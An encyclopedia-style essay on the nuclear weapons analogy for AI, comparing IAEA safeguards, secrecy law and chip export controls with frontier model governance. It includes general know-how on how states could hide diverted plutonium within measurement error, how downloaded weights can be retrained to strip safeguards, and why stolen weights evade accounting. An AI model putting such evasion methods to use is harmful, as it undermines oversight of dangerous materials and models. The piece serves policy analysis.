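# The nuclear weapons analogy for AI, and whether the most advanced technology should stay in civilian hands

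## What is being compared, and what "civilian hands" means

The nuclear weapons analogy for AI compares advanced artificial intelligence with nuclear weapons, and with the institutions that governments set up to build, own and police them. Officials, company executives and scholars use it to argue about who may build, hold and use the strongest AI systems. Writers have also likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judged that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over the others and now appears everywhere in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press.

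Nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, meaning they can serve peaceful ends and harmful or military ones. How much follows from this is disputed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. It reports a recurring objection that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with uses across most of the economy.

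### Frontier AI and model weights

The AI in the comparison is usually frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change quickly, and one that counted as frontier AI in 2023 is now far behind. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that four years earlier models could hardly produce one line of working code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading AI firms.

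A developer makes such a model by running an enormous computation on specialised chips. The computation adjusts a huge set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model answers well. Anyone who has the file of weights and suitable hardware can run or alter a copy without the developer knowing. People who compare AI with the bomb sometimes mean the weights, but they can also mean the chips, the danger that future systems might pose, or the national effort needed to build those systems first.

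### The ladder of access

Access to a frontier model comes in degrees, from reading about it to building a competitor.

| Kind of access | What it lets a person do | Can anyone take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the research | Learn how a model works and how its builders trained it | No: readers keep what they have learned |
| Using a hosted model with model safeguards | Get answers, code and other work from the model, which refuses some requests | Yes: the developer can close the account or withdraw the model |
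| Using a less restricted version | Get the same kinds of work with fewer refusals, for example in computer security | Yes, by the same means |
| Downloading the weights | Run the model in private, retrain it, remove its safeguards, pass on copies | No |
| Training a rival model | Decide what the model can do and who else may have it | Hardly: others can withhold chips beforehand, but afterwards only the law or force can reach the builder |

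Hosted access, the use of a model on its developer's servers, leaves the developer with a great deal of control. The user sends a request over the internet and receives an answer, while the weights stay in the data centre. The developer can therefore apply model safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests) at several points, and can fix a fault for every user at once. But the developer cannot take back an answer, so someone who has obtained working attack code still has it after losing their account.

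Trusted access gives vetted users a stronger or less restricted model than the public gets. Anthropic does this with its two top products, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, described Fable 5 in June 2026 as the public version of Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is on general release with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic can move a customer between the two without training anything new.

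The developer loses that control once someone downloads the weights, which anyone can do with an open-weight model. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that many advanced models are at least partly open in this way. The downloaded weights retain any caution the developer trained into them, but the new holder can train it out. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, which the holder no longer needs. A developer who regrets the release can stop offering the file but cannot recall the copies. A thief who steals the weights of a closed model ends up in the same position as someone who downloaded an open one.

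Having a model is far from being able to build the next one. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei applied this distinction to states. He wrote that some undemocratic countries host large data centres and could seize them to run frontier AI at scale, but that this would not enable them to push the frontier forward. To do that, a country needs its own frontier developers and large numbers of advanced chips. Amodei called chips and the tools for making them the single greatest bottleneck. Governments that want to stop a rival from training its own models have therefore concentrated on restricting chip sales.

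### Three meanings of "civilian hands"

In the oldest sense, a technology is in civilian hands when a civilian public agency holds it instead of the military. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the American bomb programme in civilian hands in this sense by transferring it from the Army to a new Atomic Energy Commission under five civilian commissioners. The Act also made the Commission the owner of the country's fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. No private company could own any, so civilian control was also a state monopoly. Part of this arrangement survives, since the Department of Energy, a civilian department, oversees the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia.

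The phrase can also mean private firms as opposed to the state. Frontier AI in the United States is in civilian hands in this sense, since companies build it and own the weights. But the public may still not have access to it. Anthropic is a private company, and ordinary customers cannot get Mythos. Privately owned AI can also have government users. Amodei explains that Anthropic considers it important to supply AI to the intelligence and defence services of the United States and its democratic allies.

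Private control may also mean control by very few people. Gibbons drew a parallel with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She wrote that the heads of AI companies do not launch weapons, but they too are single individuals, and they decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. Amodei conceded much of this about his own industry. On his list of the actors most likely to misuse powerful AI to seize or hold power, AI companies come fourth, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. In his view, the main things the companies lack are the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

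Finally, "civilian hands" can mean the general public rather than a few institutions. Open-weight release goes furthest towards this, but it also lets any army download the model. Two people who want AI to stay civilian may therefore vote differently if one means "not military" and the other means "available to everyone".

### Who made the comparison, and what they wanted from it

The comparison predates the current generation of models. According to AI Frontiers, Bill Gates described AI and nuclear technology in 2019 as rare examples of technologies that are both promising and dangerous. The comparison became a political argument in May 2023, when two documents appeared within nine days of each other.

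The first, published on 22 May, was OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the company's leaders. By superintelligence they meant future systems dramatically more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across all kinds of thinking. They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for such systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspection that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. For any project above a set threshold of capability or computing power, its AI counterpart could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deploys a model. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold could continue without licences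 or audits. The three wanted nuclear-style control only for future systems because they thought the models of 2023 carried risks of the same order as other internet technologies.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement, signed by a long list of people, calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the pioneering researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; leaders of Meta had not signed. The statement compares the size of two dangers and proposes no institution. In the release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, went further. He urged AI researchers to have the conversations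 that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb was built, and cited cooperation against nuclear war as proof that countries can manage such a risk together.

Eighteen months later the comparison served the opposite purpose. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China, put AI at the top of its recommendations. In its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members voted to approve, the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, the executive branch would get authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top grade in the system that moves government orders to the front of a supplier's queue.

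This recommendation copies the wartime project's funding and urgency but omits much of the rest. The Army ran the original project in secret, and the government owned what it produced. The commissioners asked for neither secrecy nor state ownership here. Under their plan, private firms would build AI while the Pentagon set the priorities. Whether that would leave AI in civilian hands depends on what the phrase means.

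The energy secretary, Chris Wright, took up the race theme on 28 February 2025 when he visited Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the wartime Manhattan Project had enriched uranium. WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* reports that he used the title phrase in speaking to reporters and called it critical that the United States win the race, as it had the first time. The official statement, in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), uses the slightly milder phrase "a new Manhattan Project".

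The event that day was modest by comparison. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* describes a "1,000 Scientists AI Jam Session", in which researchers from nine national laboratories worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to try out commercial models. Brockman, who had co-signed OpenAI's proposal for an international inspectorate less than two years earlier, appeared beside Wright at the news conference.

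The nuclear comparison can support such different demands because nuclear history contains precedents for all of them. People who invoke the Manhattan Project are drawing on the years from 1942 to 1945, when a state raced to get a weapon first, while those who invoke the IAEA are drawing on the inspections that came later. Scholars also choose different periods. In one of the works that Hatz reviewed, Hendrycks and his co-authors (2025) adapted the Cold War logic of mutual assured destruction, arguing that if rival states can sabotage each other's AI infrastructure, none will dare to bid for dominance. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) follows President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme and proposes that leading states share the benefits of AI widely while withholding key inputs from countries that stay outside the arrangement.

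In January 2026 Amodei used the comparison to argue against chip exports. The Trump administration was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, and on 20 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he called this crazy. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published the same month, repeats the comparison without "a bit" and adds that the seller is "bragging that the missile casings are made by Boeing". He was arguing there against the claim that spreading American technology abroad helps America win.

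Both versions compare chips to the bomb, which is odd, since chips are an ingredient. Barron's' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Compares AI Risks to Nuclear Weapons, Proposes Safeguards* quotes him as saying that powerful models may soon look less like aircraft or cars and "more like weaponizable nuclear materials", which makes the model itself the ingredient. The difference matters for policy because the chip comparison is a case for stopping a sale to one country, while the model comparison is a case for controls on models wherever they are.

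Thompson used Amodei's comparison to argue against Anthropic's position in its dispute with the Pentagon over the military's use of its models. He argued that if AI is powerful enough to deserve the comparison, the companies that build it cannot expect to control how governments use it, any more than a private maker of nuclear weapons could. TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) summarises the argument and notes that he framed it as descriptive. It still points towards state command, since he also objected that Anthropic's refusal would leave private executives, rather than a democratic process, in control of a potential primary source of national power. On chips, he reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Amodei, warning that cutting China off from Taiwan's chip industry could give Beijing a rational motive to disable TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, rather than accept permanent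 inferiority in AI.

Calls for international control continue. In 2026 Anthropic was pressing its competitors towards what Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, called an unprecedented regime of AI arms control. Others want to begin with domestic law. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, is modeled on the rules for nuclear plants and materials. Federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) similarly argue from the nuclear record that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than designing an international framework.

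## How nuclear technology is kept out of general use

Governments restrict nuclear technology by controlling the materials that go into a bomb, the knowledge of how to make one, the ownership of plants and material, and the terms on which countries share the technology for peaceful uses. Much of the system depends on controlling the materials, because nobody can build a bomb without them and they are very hard to produce.

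### Materials

A nuclear explosion needs kilograms of fissile material, whose atoms split and release more neutrons when a neutron of any energy hits them. In practice this means plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Carl Robichaud, writing in *Asterisk* in 2023, called these materials the limiting factor for nuclear weapons. Nobody can mine either of them, because plutonium occurs in nature only in traces and only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the fissile isotope uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. A country that wants a bomb therefore first needs an industrial plant to produce plutonium or enrich uranium.

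An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, which is mostly uranium-238. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than 1%. Most modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in fast centrifuges. The heavier molecules drift outwards, leaving the gas nearer the middle very slightly richer in uranium-235. Pipes carry that gas to the next centrifuge to repeat the process, and a plant often uses thousands of centrifuges.

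A plant that makes reactor fuel can do most of the work of making bomb material, because most of the uranium-238 is removed early in enrichment. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If the plant loses none of those 7, it must remove about 844 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 4.5% uranium-235, a level suitable for power stations. Removing another 121 brings the uranium to 20%, the point at which the IAEA starts to call it highly enriched. Removing a further 23 takes it to 60%, and 4 more to the weapons-grade level of 90%.

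Plutonium is made in reactors, where uranium-238 in the fuel captures a neutron and turns into plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays. Reprocessing then separates the plutonium from the used fuel. Ordinary chemistry can do this because plutonium is a different element from uranium, but used fuel is so radioactive that operators have to work by remote control behind heavy shielding. The nuclear power industry uses enrichment to make fuel and reprocessing to recycle it, so the existence of a plant does not show whether its owner wants it for power or weapons.

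### How inspectors look for missing material

The IAEA scales its inspections to the "significant quantity". Its safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The glossary also estimates how long it would take to turn each form of material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
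|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Compounds of either, not yet used in a reactor | As above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either one inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3 to 12 months |

These times assume that the country already has the necessary workshops and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. Inspectors use them to decide how often to check, since monthly visits are too infrequent for material that could become a bomb in a week and more frequent than necessary for natural uranium.

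George Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the significant quantity is not the minimum amount of material needed for a bomb, although people often assume it is. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded. Member states therefore treat a technical threshold as a political question. Moore thinks the current figure arguably leaves a gap, since someone might divert enough material for a weapon without reaching the threshold.

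The search for a missing amount begins with something like a shop's stocktaking. The operator measures the stock in part of a plant, records everything that enters or leaves, and measures again at the end of the period. The IAEA checks the figures with its own measurements. Any gap between the books and the final measurement is called "material unaccounted for":

*Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock*

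A store that starts with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should hold 110 kg. If inspectors find 108 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. When the material is in countable items, such as a reactor's fuel assemblies, the unaccounted amount should be zero, and any other amount calls for an investigation. But plants that handle powder, liquid or gas almost never get zero, because some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has some error.

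At a large plant, measurement error can hide the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% (one standard deviation) in the plutonium balance of a reprocessing plant. If 800 kg of plutonium passes through between stocktakings, 1% is 8 kg, which is one "significant quantity", the IAEA's term for roughly the amount needed to make a bomb. If inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a loss and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the loss must reach about 3.3 standard deviations, or 26 kg, before the accounts alone can meet that standard.

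Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and environmental samples, and check that the plant matches its declared design. The glossary lists ways a state might try to deceive them. The state might substitute dummy fuel assemblies, falsify shipping records, or borrow material from another site during an inspection. It might also remove small amounts over many months so that measurement error hides the loss.

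Inspectors can use accounting to check a country's claims about its declared sites, but not to find undeclared ones. According to Robichaud, the IAEA learned this in the 1990s, when it discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The protocol applies only in countries that have accepted it, about 140 when Robichaud was writing.

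Inspectors also need to be let in. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day Israel and the United States began a 12-day bombing campaign. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

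Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency had also been unable to verify Iran's stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, though the agency's guidelines call for a check every month. If all of it were enriched to 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of American attack. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but it also left the outside world knowing less about the most important material, the enriched uranium.

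### Knowledge

Physicists began to keep nuclear secrets before any government asked them to. According to Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, Leo Szilard and other physicists pressed their colleagues from 1939 to hold back papers on fission. By June 1940 a committee of American scientists was reviewing such papers before publication. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists had also measured graphite, but they got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained enough of. Secrecy helped in this case because publishing the paper would have corrected their mistake.

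After the war, Congress wrote nuclear secrecy into law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft would have left basic research free and restricted only the related technical information, but the drafters struggled to separate the two. News of Soviet atomic espionage in early 1946 strengthened the case for tight control. The final Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The Atomic Energy Commission could release whatever it judged safe to publish.

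Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified" because it is secret from the moment it is created, whereas other government information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. Officials can only decide to release Restricted Data. Quist points out that it need not belong to the government or come from it. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home, without ever seeing a classified document, may have produced something that the law forbids her to share. The 1946 Act allowed the death penalty for passing on Restricted Data, but only if the offender meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it.

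The government tested this power against the press in 1979. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret", an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland, who maintained that he had drawn on unclassified sources. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication, arguing that even public information could become dangerous when someone combined it. The lawyer James Goodale noted in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that under this theory the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information beforehand or leaked it.

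Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction later that month. His opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large, sophisticated industry and teams of skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one sooner by steering it away from unproductive approaches. As an example, he cited French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of their equations for a chain reaction, an error that nobody noticed for about a year.

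Warren decided the case by comparing the harm from each possible mistake. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which no court could undo. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. The defendants relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren answered that those papers were historical, and that in this case Congress had passed a law against disclosing this kind of information.

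The injunction did not keep the information secret. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also published. The government gave up the case, the appeal ended on 1 October, and The Progressive ran the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the government may stop people from publishing information that is born secret. Warren's reasoning suggests that the loss of secrecy was tolerable because a reader of the article still had no fissile material and no industry to process it.

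### Ownership

The 1946 Act also settled who would run the American programme. The Army had favoured an earlier proposal, the May-Johnson bill, which would also have set up a commission. In October 1945, President Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime project, testified for the bill, and J. Robert Oppenheimer and some other leading physicists found it acceptable. Many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories objected that it would keep research under military control in peacetime. They particularly disliked its penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security violations. Their campaign slowed the bill, and Truman withdrew his support.

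McMahon introduced his replacement bill in December 1945. Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role too small, and because it gave civilians custody of the weapons. Congress passed it anyway, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The scientists had won a civilian commission, but not the openness they wanted. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that last-minute changes added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets. The maximum penalty was death, far harsher than anything the scientists had complained of in the May-Johnson bill.

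The armed forces kept some influence over the Commission's work. An officer had to head its Division of Military Application, and a committee from the War and Navy Departments could take objections to the service secretaries, who could take them to the president. The Commission could make bombs only with the president's consent, renewed at least once a year. Under Truman, the Commission also kept custody of almost the whole stockpile. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the military took custody of nearly every weapon, and civilian control came to mean that the military needed the president's authority to use one.

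The Act shut private owners out almost completely. The Commission owned the fissionable material and any plant that could make enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Congress revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and compensated the holders. Companies could run the Commission's plants under contract, subject to frequent inspection, and the Commission could lend researchers material in amounts too small for a weapon. Any commercial use needed a licence, which the Commission could issue only after reporting on that use and giving Congress 90 days to consider the report.

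In 1946 Congress declared that nobody could yet determine how civilian uses of atomic energy would affect society. In 1954 it passed a new Atomic Energy Act, which began with the statement that atomic energy had peaceful as well as military applications. The Act let private companies build and own nuclear reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, while bombs remained a state monopoly. The government owned the reactor fuel and leased it to the companies until 1964, when Congress allowed private ownership of fuel too. In 1974 Congress broke up the Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave reactor licensing to a separate regulator.

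American nuclear technology passed into civilian hands, in that a civilian agency took over the weapons programme and private firms took up nuclear power, but it never passed to the general public. An electricity company may own a reactor, but it has to show the regulator that it can run the plant safely and guard the fuel.

### Sharing on conditions

While it was still the only country with the bomb, the United States proposed to hand the technology over to an international body. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written for the State Department in March 1946, argued that inspection would be a weak safeguard if nations could own enrichment plants, because inspectors would have to judge what each owner intended, and intentions can change. It proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work itself, leaving nations the harmless uses. Any national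 enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge intentions.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. It added punishment for violators that no great power could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused. In the scholarship Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, while Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. The Soviet Union might have refused even a fairer offer. Robichaud quotes a later recollection by Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, who was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

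The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949, sooner than American intelligence had expected. A report earlier that year had put the most likely date at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at 1950. Britain had worked on the wartime project, but the 1946 Act's ban on sharing information abroad cut it off. It tested its own weapon in 1952.

With the monopoly gone, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to promote the peaceful uses of the atom in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. This became the IAEA, founded in 1957. The 1954 Act still barred exchanges of Restricted Data with other nations, but now allowed exceptions for some kinds of cooperation. The United States then supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries in return for promises of peaceful use. Atoms for Peace let nations own the facilities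 and relied on promises and inspection to keep them peaceful, an arrangement the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had judged too weak.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this practice into a general bargain. Five countries that had already tested weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could join as nuclear-weapon states, although France and China stayed out until 1992. Other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, with help in developing it. The nuclear powers also promised them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline for this.

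Inspections, like obligations, are unequal across states. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA checks only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states, which may also withdraw material from safeguards. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, safeguards cover only particular items and sites. The treaty allows its other members peaceful uses that can include enrichment and reprocessing, so a member can meet all its commitments and still be, in Robichaud's phrase, "a screw's turn from assembling a weapon".

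### Few nuclear states, and some civilian help

The system has done well compared with early forecasts. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He was relying on a secret Pentagon study that named eight likely newcomers by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973. India and South Africa built one later, and the other four never did. South Africa built six warheads in total and then dismantled them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

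The controls' contribution to this is harder to establish. Robichaud thinks that most countries don't have the bomb because they weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it. Military alliances made a weapon less necessary for many of them, the threat of sanctions or attack made it riskier, and over time a norm developed against having one. Export controls and inspections made building a weapon slower, more expensive and more likely to be detected. But poor countries such as North Korea and Pakistan still succeeded, so the controls cannot have been an absolute barrier. They probably worked best on undecided governments.

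However, civilian assistance helped some countries towards a bomb, and India is the standard example. Canada supplied India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water. India promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes. It then separated plutonium from the reactor's used fuel in its own plant and exploded a device in May 1974. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosive" and maintained that it had broken no promise. It had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and CIRUS was not under IAEA safeguards.

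Supplier countries tightened their rules in response. They drew up a "trigger list" of items that they would export only under IAEA safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate limits on sensitive technology. These rules could not stop theft. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriched uranium for civilian reactors. He stole centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, where they became the basis of a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

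Scholars have studied whether India was an exception. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that peaceful nuclear aid makes weapons programmes more likely, especially in countries that face a military threat. Those countries may also be the most eager for aid, so it is hard to tell whether the aid leads to the programmes. Most recipients never built a bomb, including Japan and West Germany, which were both on the Pentagon's list and had large nuclear industries. About two dozen countries still keep part of the capability to build one as a hedge, which the treaty allows.

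## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

Arguments for carrying a policy over from nuclear weapons to AI usually don't explain why the policy worked. They start from a successful control, such as inspecting uranium stocks, and conclude that something similar would work for AI. Inspectors can keep track of uranium because it is scarce and radioactive, and because nobody can turn one kilogram into two. The conclusion holds for AI only if AI depends on something with the same properties. Similarities and differences unrelated to why the control worked don't affect the argument.

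Nuclear controls rely on several different properties, so AI may suit one control and not another.

| Nuclear control | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Accounting for material | A physical input that nobody can copy, in amounts that inspectors can measure |
| Export controls | Few suppliers, and no easy substitute for what they sell |
| Secrecy about designs | Few outsiders able to work out the design for themselves |
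| State ownership | Few private uses that the public would miss |
| Licences for reactors | A known operator, and a site that a regulator can visit |
| Sharing on conditions | A way to supply the benefits without supplying the weapon |

It is also hard to tell whether a nuclear control worked, because many countries had other reasons not to build a bomb. In work that Hatz reviewed, Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear history is a single case, and Ord notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals.

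### The size and speed of the harm

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, and some critics of the wider analogy accept that the possible harm is very large. In *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) include catastrophic risk among the similarities between the two technologies, but they also note that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has not yet caused mass deaths. The governments that negotiated over the bomb had seen what it did to Hiroshima, whereas the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe comes from tests and forecasts. Several of the scholars in Hatz's review think the lack of a comparable shock makes it harder to agree on an international agency for AI.

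AI also does harm in a different way from nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon kills many people at once, whereas Gibbons writes that AI models do their damage downstream, when people use them for malicious ends at scale. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, adds the danger of runaway automation and argues that AI resembles nuclear technology mainly in having irreversible consequences. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, a Stanford security centre, argues that nuclear winter, the slow global cooling that might follow a nuclear war, is a better parallel than the war itself. It warns that equating AI with a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

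AI Frontiers also argues that having any nuclear weapon, even an old and crude one, transforms a country's strategic position, whereas the value of an AI model depends on how well it performs, as with aircraft carriers or engines. The article acknowledges that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead. The argument is persuasive for rivalry between states, since last year's model gives little advantage over an opponent with this year's. It is weaker for crime, because a model that can break into a hospital's computers today will still be able to do so next year unless the hospital has improved its defences.

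### Chips and fissile material

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium and enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and the bomb outweigh the similarities, but they call the dependence of both on finite physical inputs a "fortunate similarity" for anyone hoping to control them. The chip supply chain also depends on very few companies. According to AI Frontiers, Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Nvidia dominates design. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China.

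A chip resembles a centrifuge more than it resembles uranium. Uranium goes into the bomb, so ten bombs need ten times as much as one. Chips can be reused after training a model, and the finished model contains none of them. Export controls on chips therefore limit who can build a model, but do nothing to a model that already exists.

A limit on computing power also goes out of date, whereas the IAEA can define a significant quantity of uranium-235 as 25 kg and keep that figure for decades, because the physics of a chain reaction does not change. Bogaart and colleagues found that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a threshold that covers only the largest companies when a government writes it could soon cover many smaller ones. Better algorithms also get more out of each chip, so developers below the threshold could build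 models that once needed far more computing power.

AI Frontiers concludes that AI has no excludable input, meaning one that a holder can keep others from obtaining or using. The article describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and says Chinese companies may eventually make equivalents. The conclusion that no input is excludable seems too strong. Smuggling shows that some chips get past the controls, but a country can receive many smuggled chips and still have far too few. The article's own account of export controls is more moderate. It says they give the controlling country a limited period of time, and that country must decide how to use it.

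### What it costs to make a copy

Copying is where the comparison fails most clearly. Suppose that a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, and that its developer stores each of them in one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A 10-gigabit network link moves ten billion bits a second:

*8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes*

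Copying the weights over a 100-megabit home connection would take about 22 hours. The original would stay where it was, so IAEA-style accounting would not detect the theft. An inspector who applied the agency's formula would find one copy in the opening stock, no recorded additions or removals, and one copy in the closing stock, leaving nothing unaccounted for.

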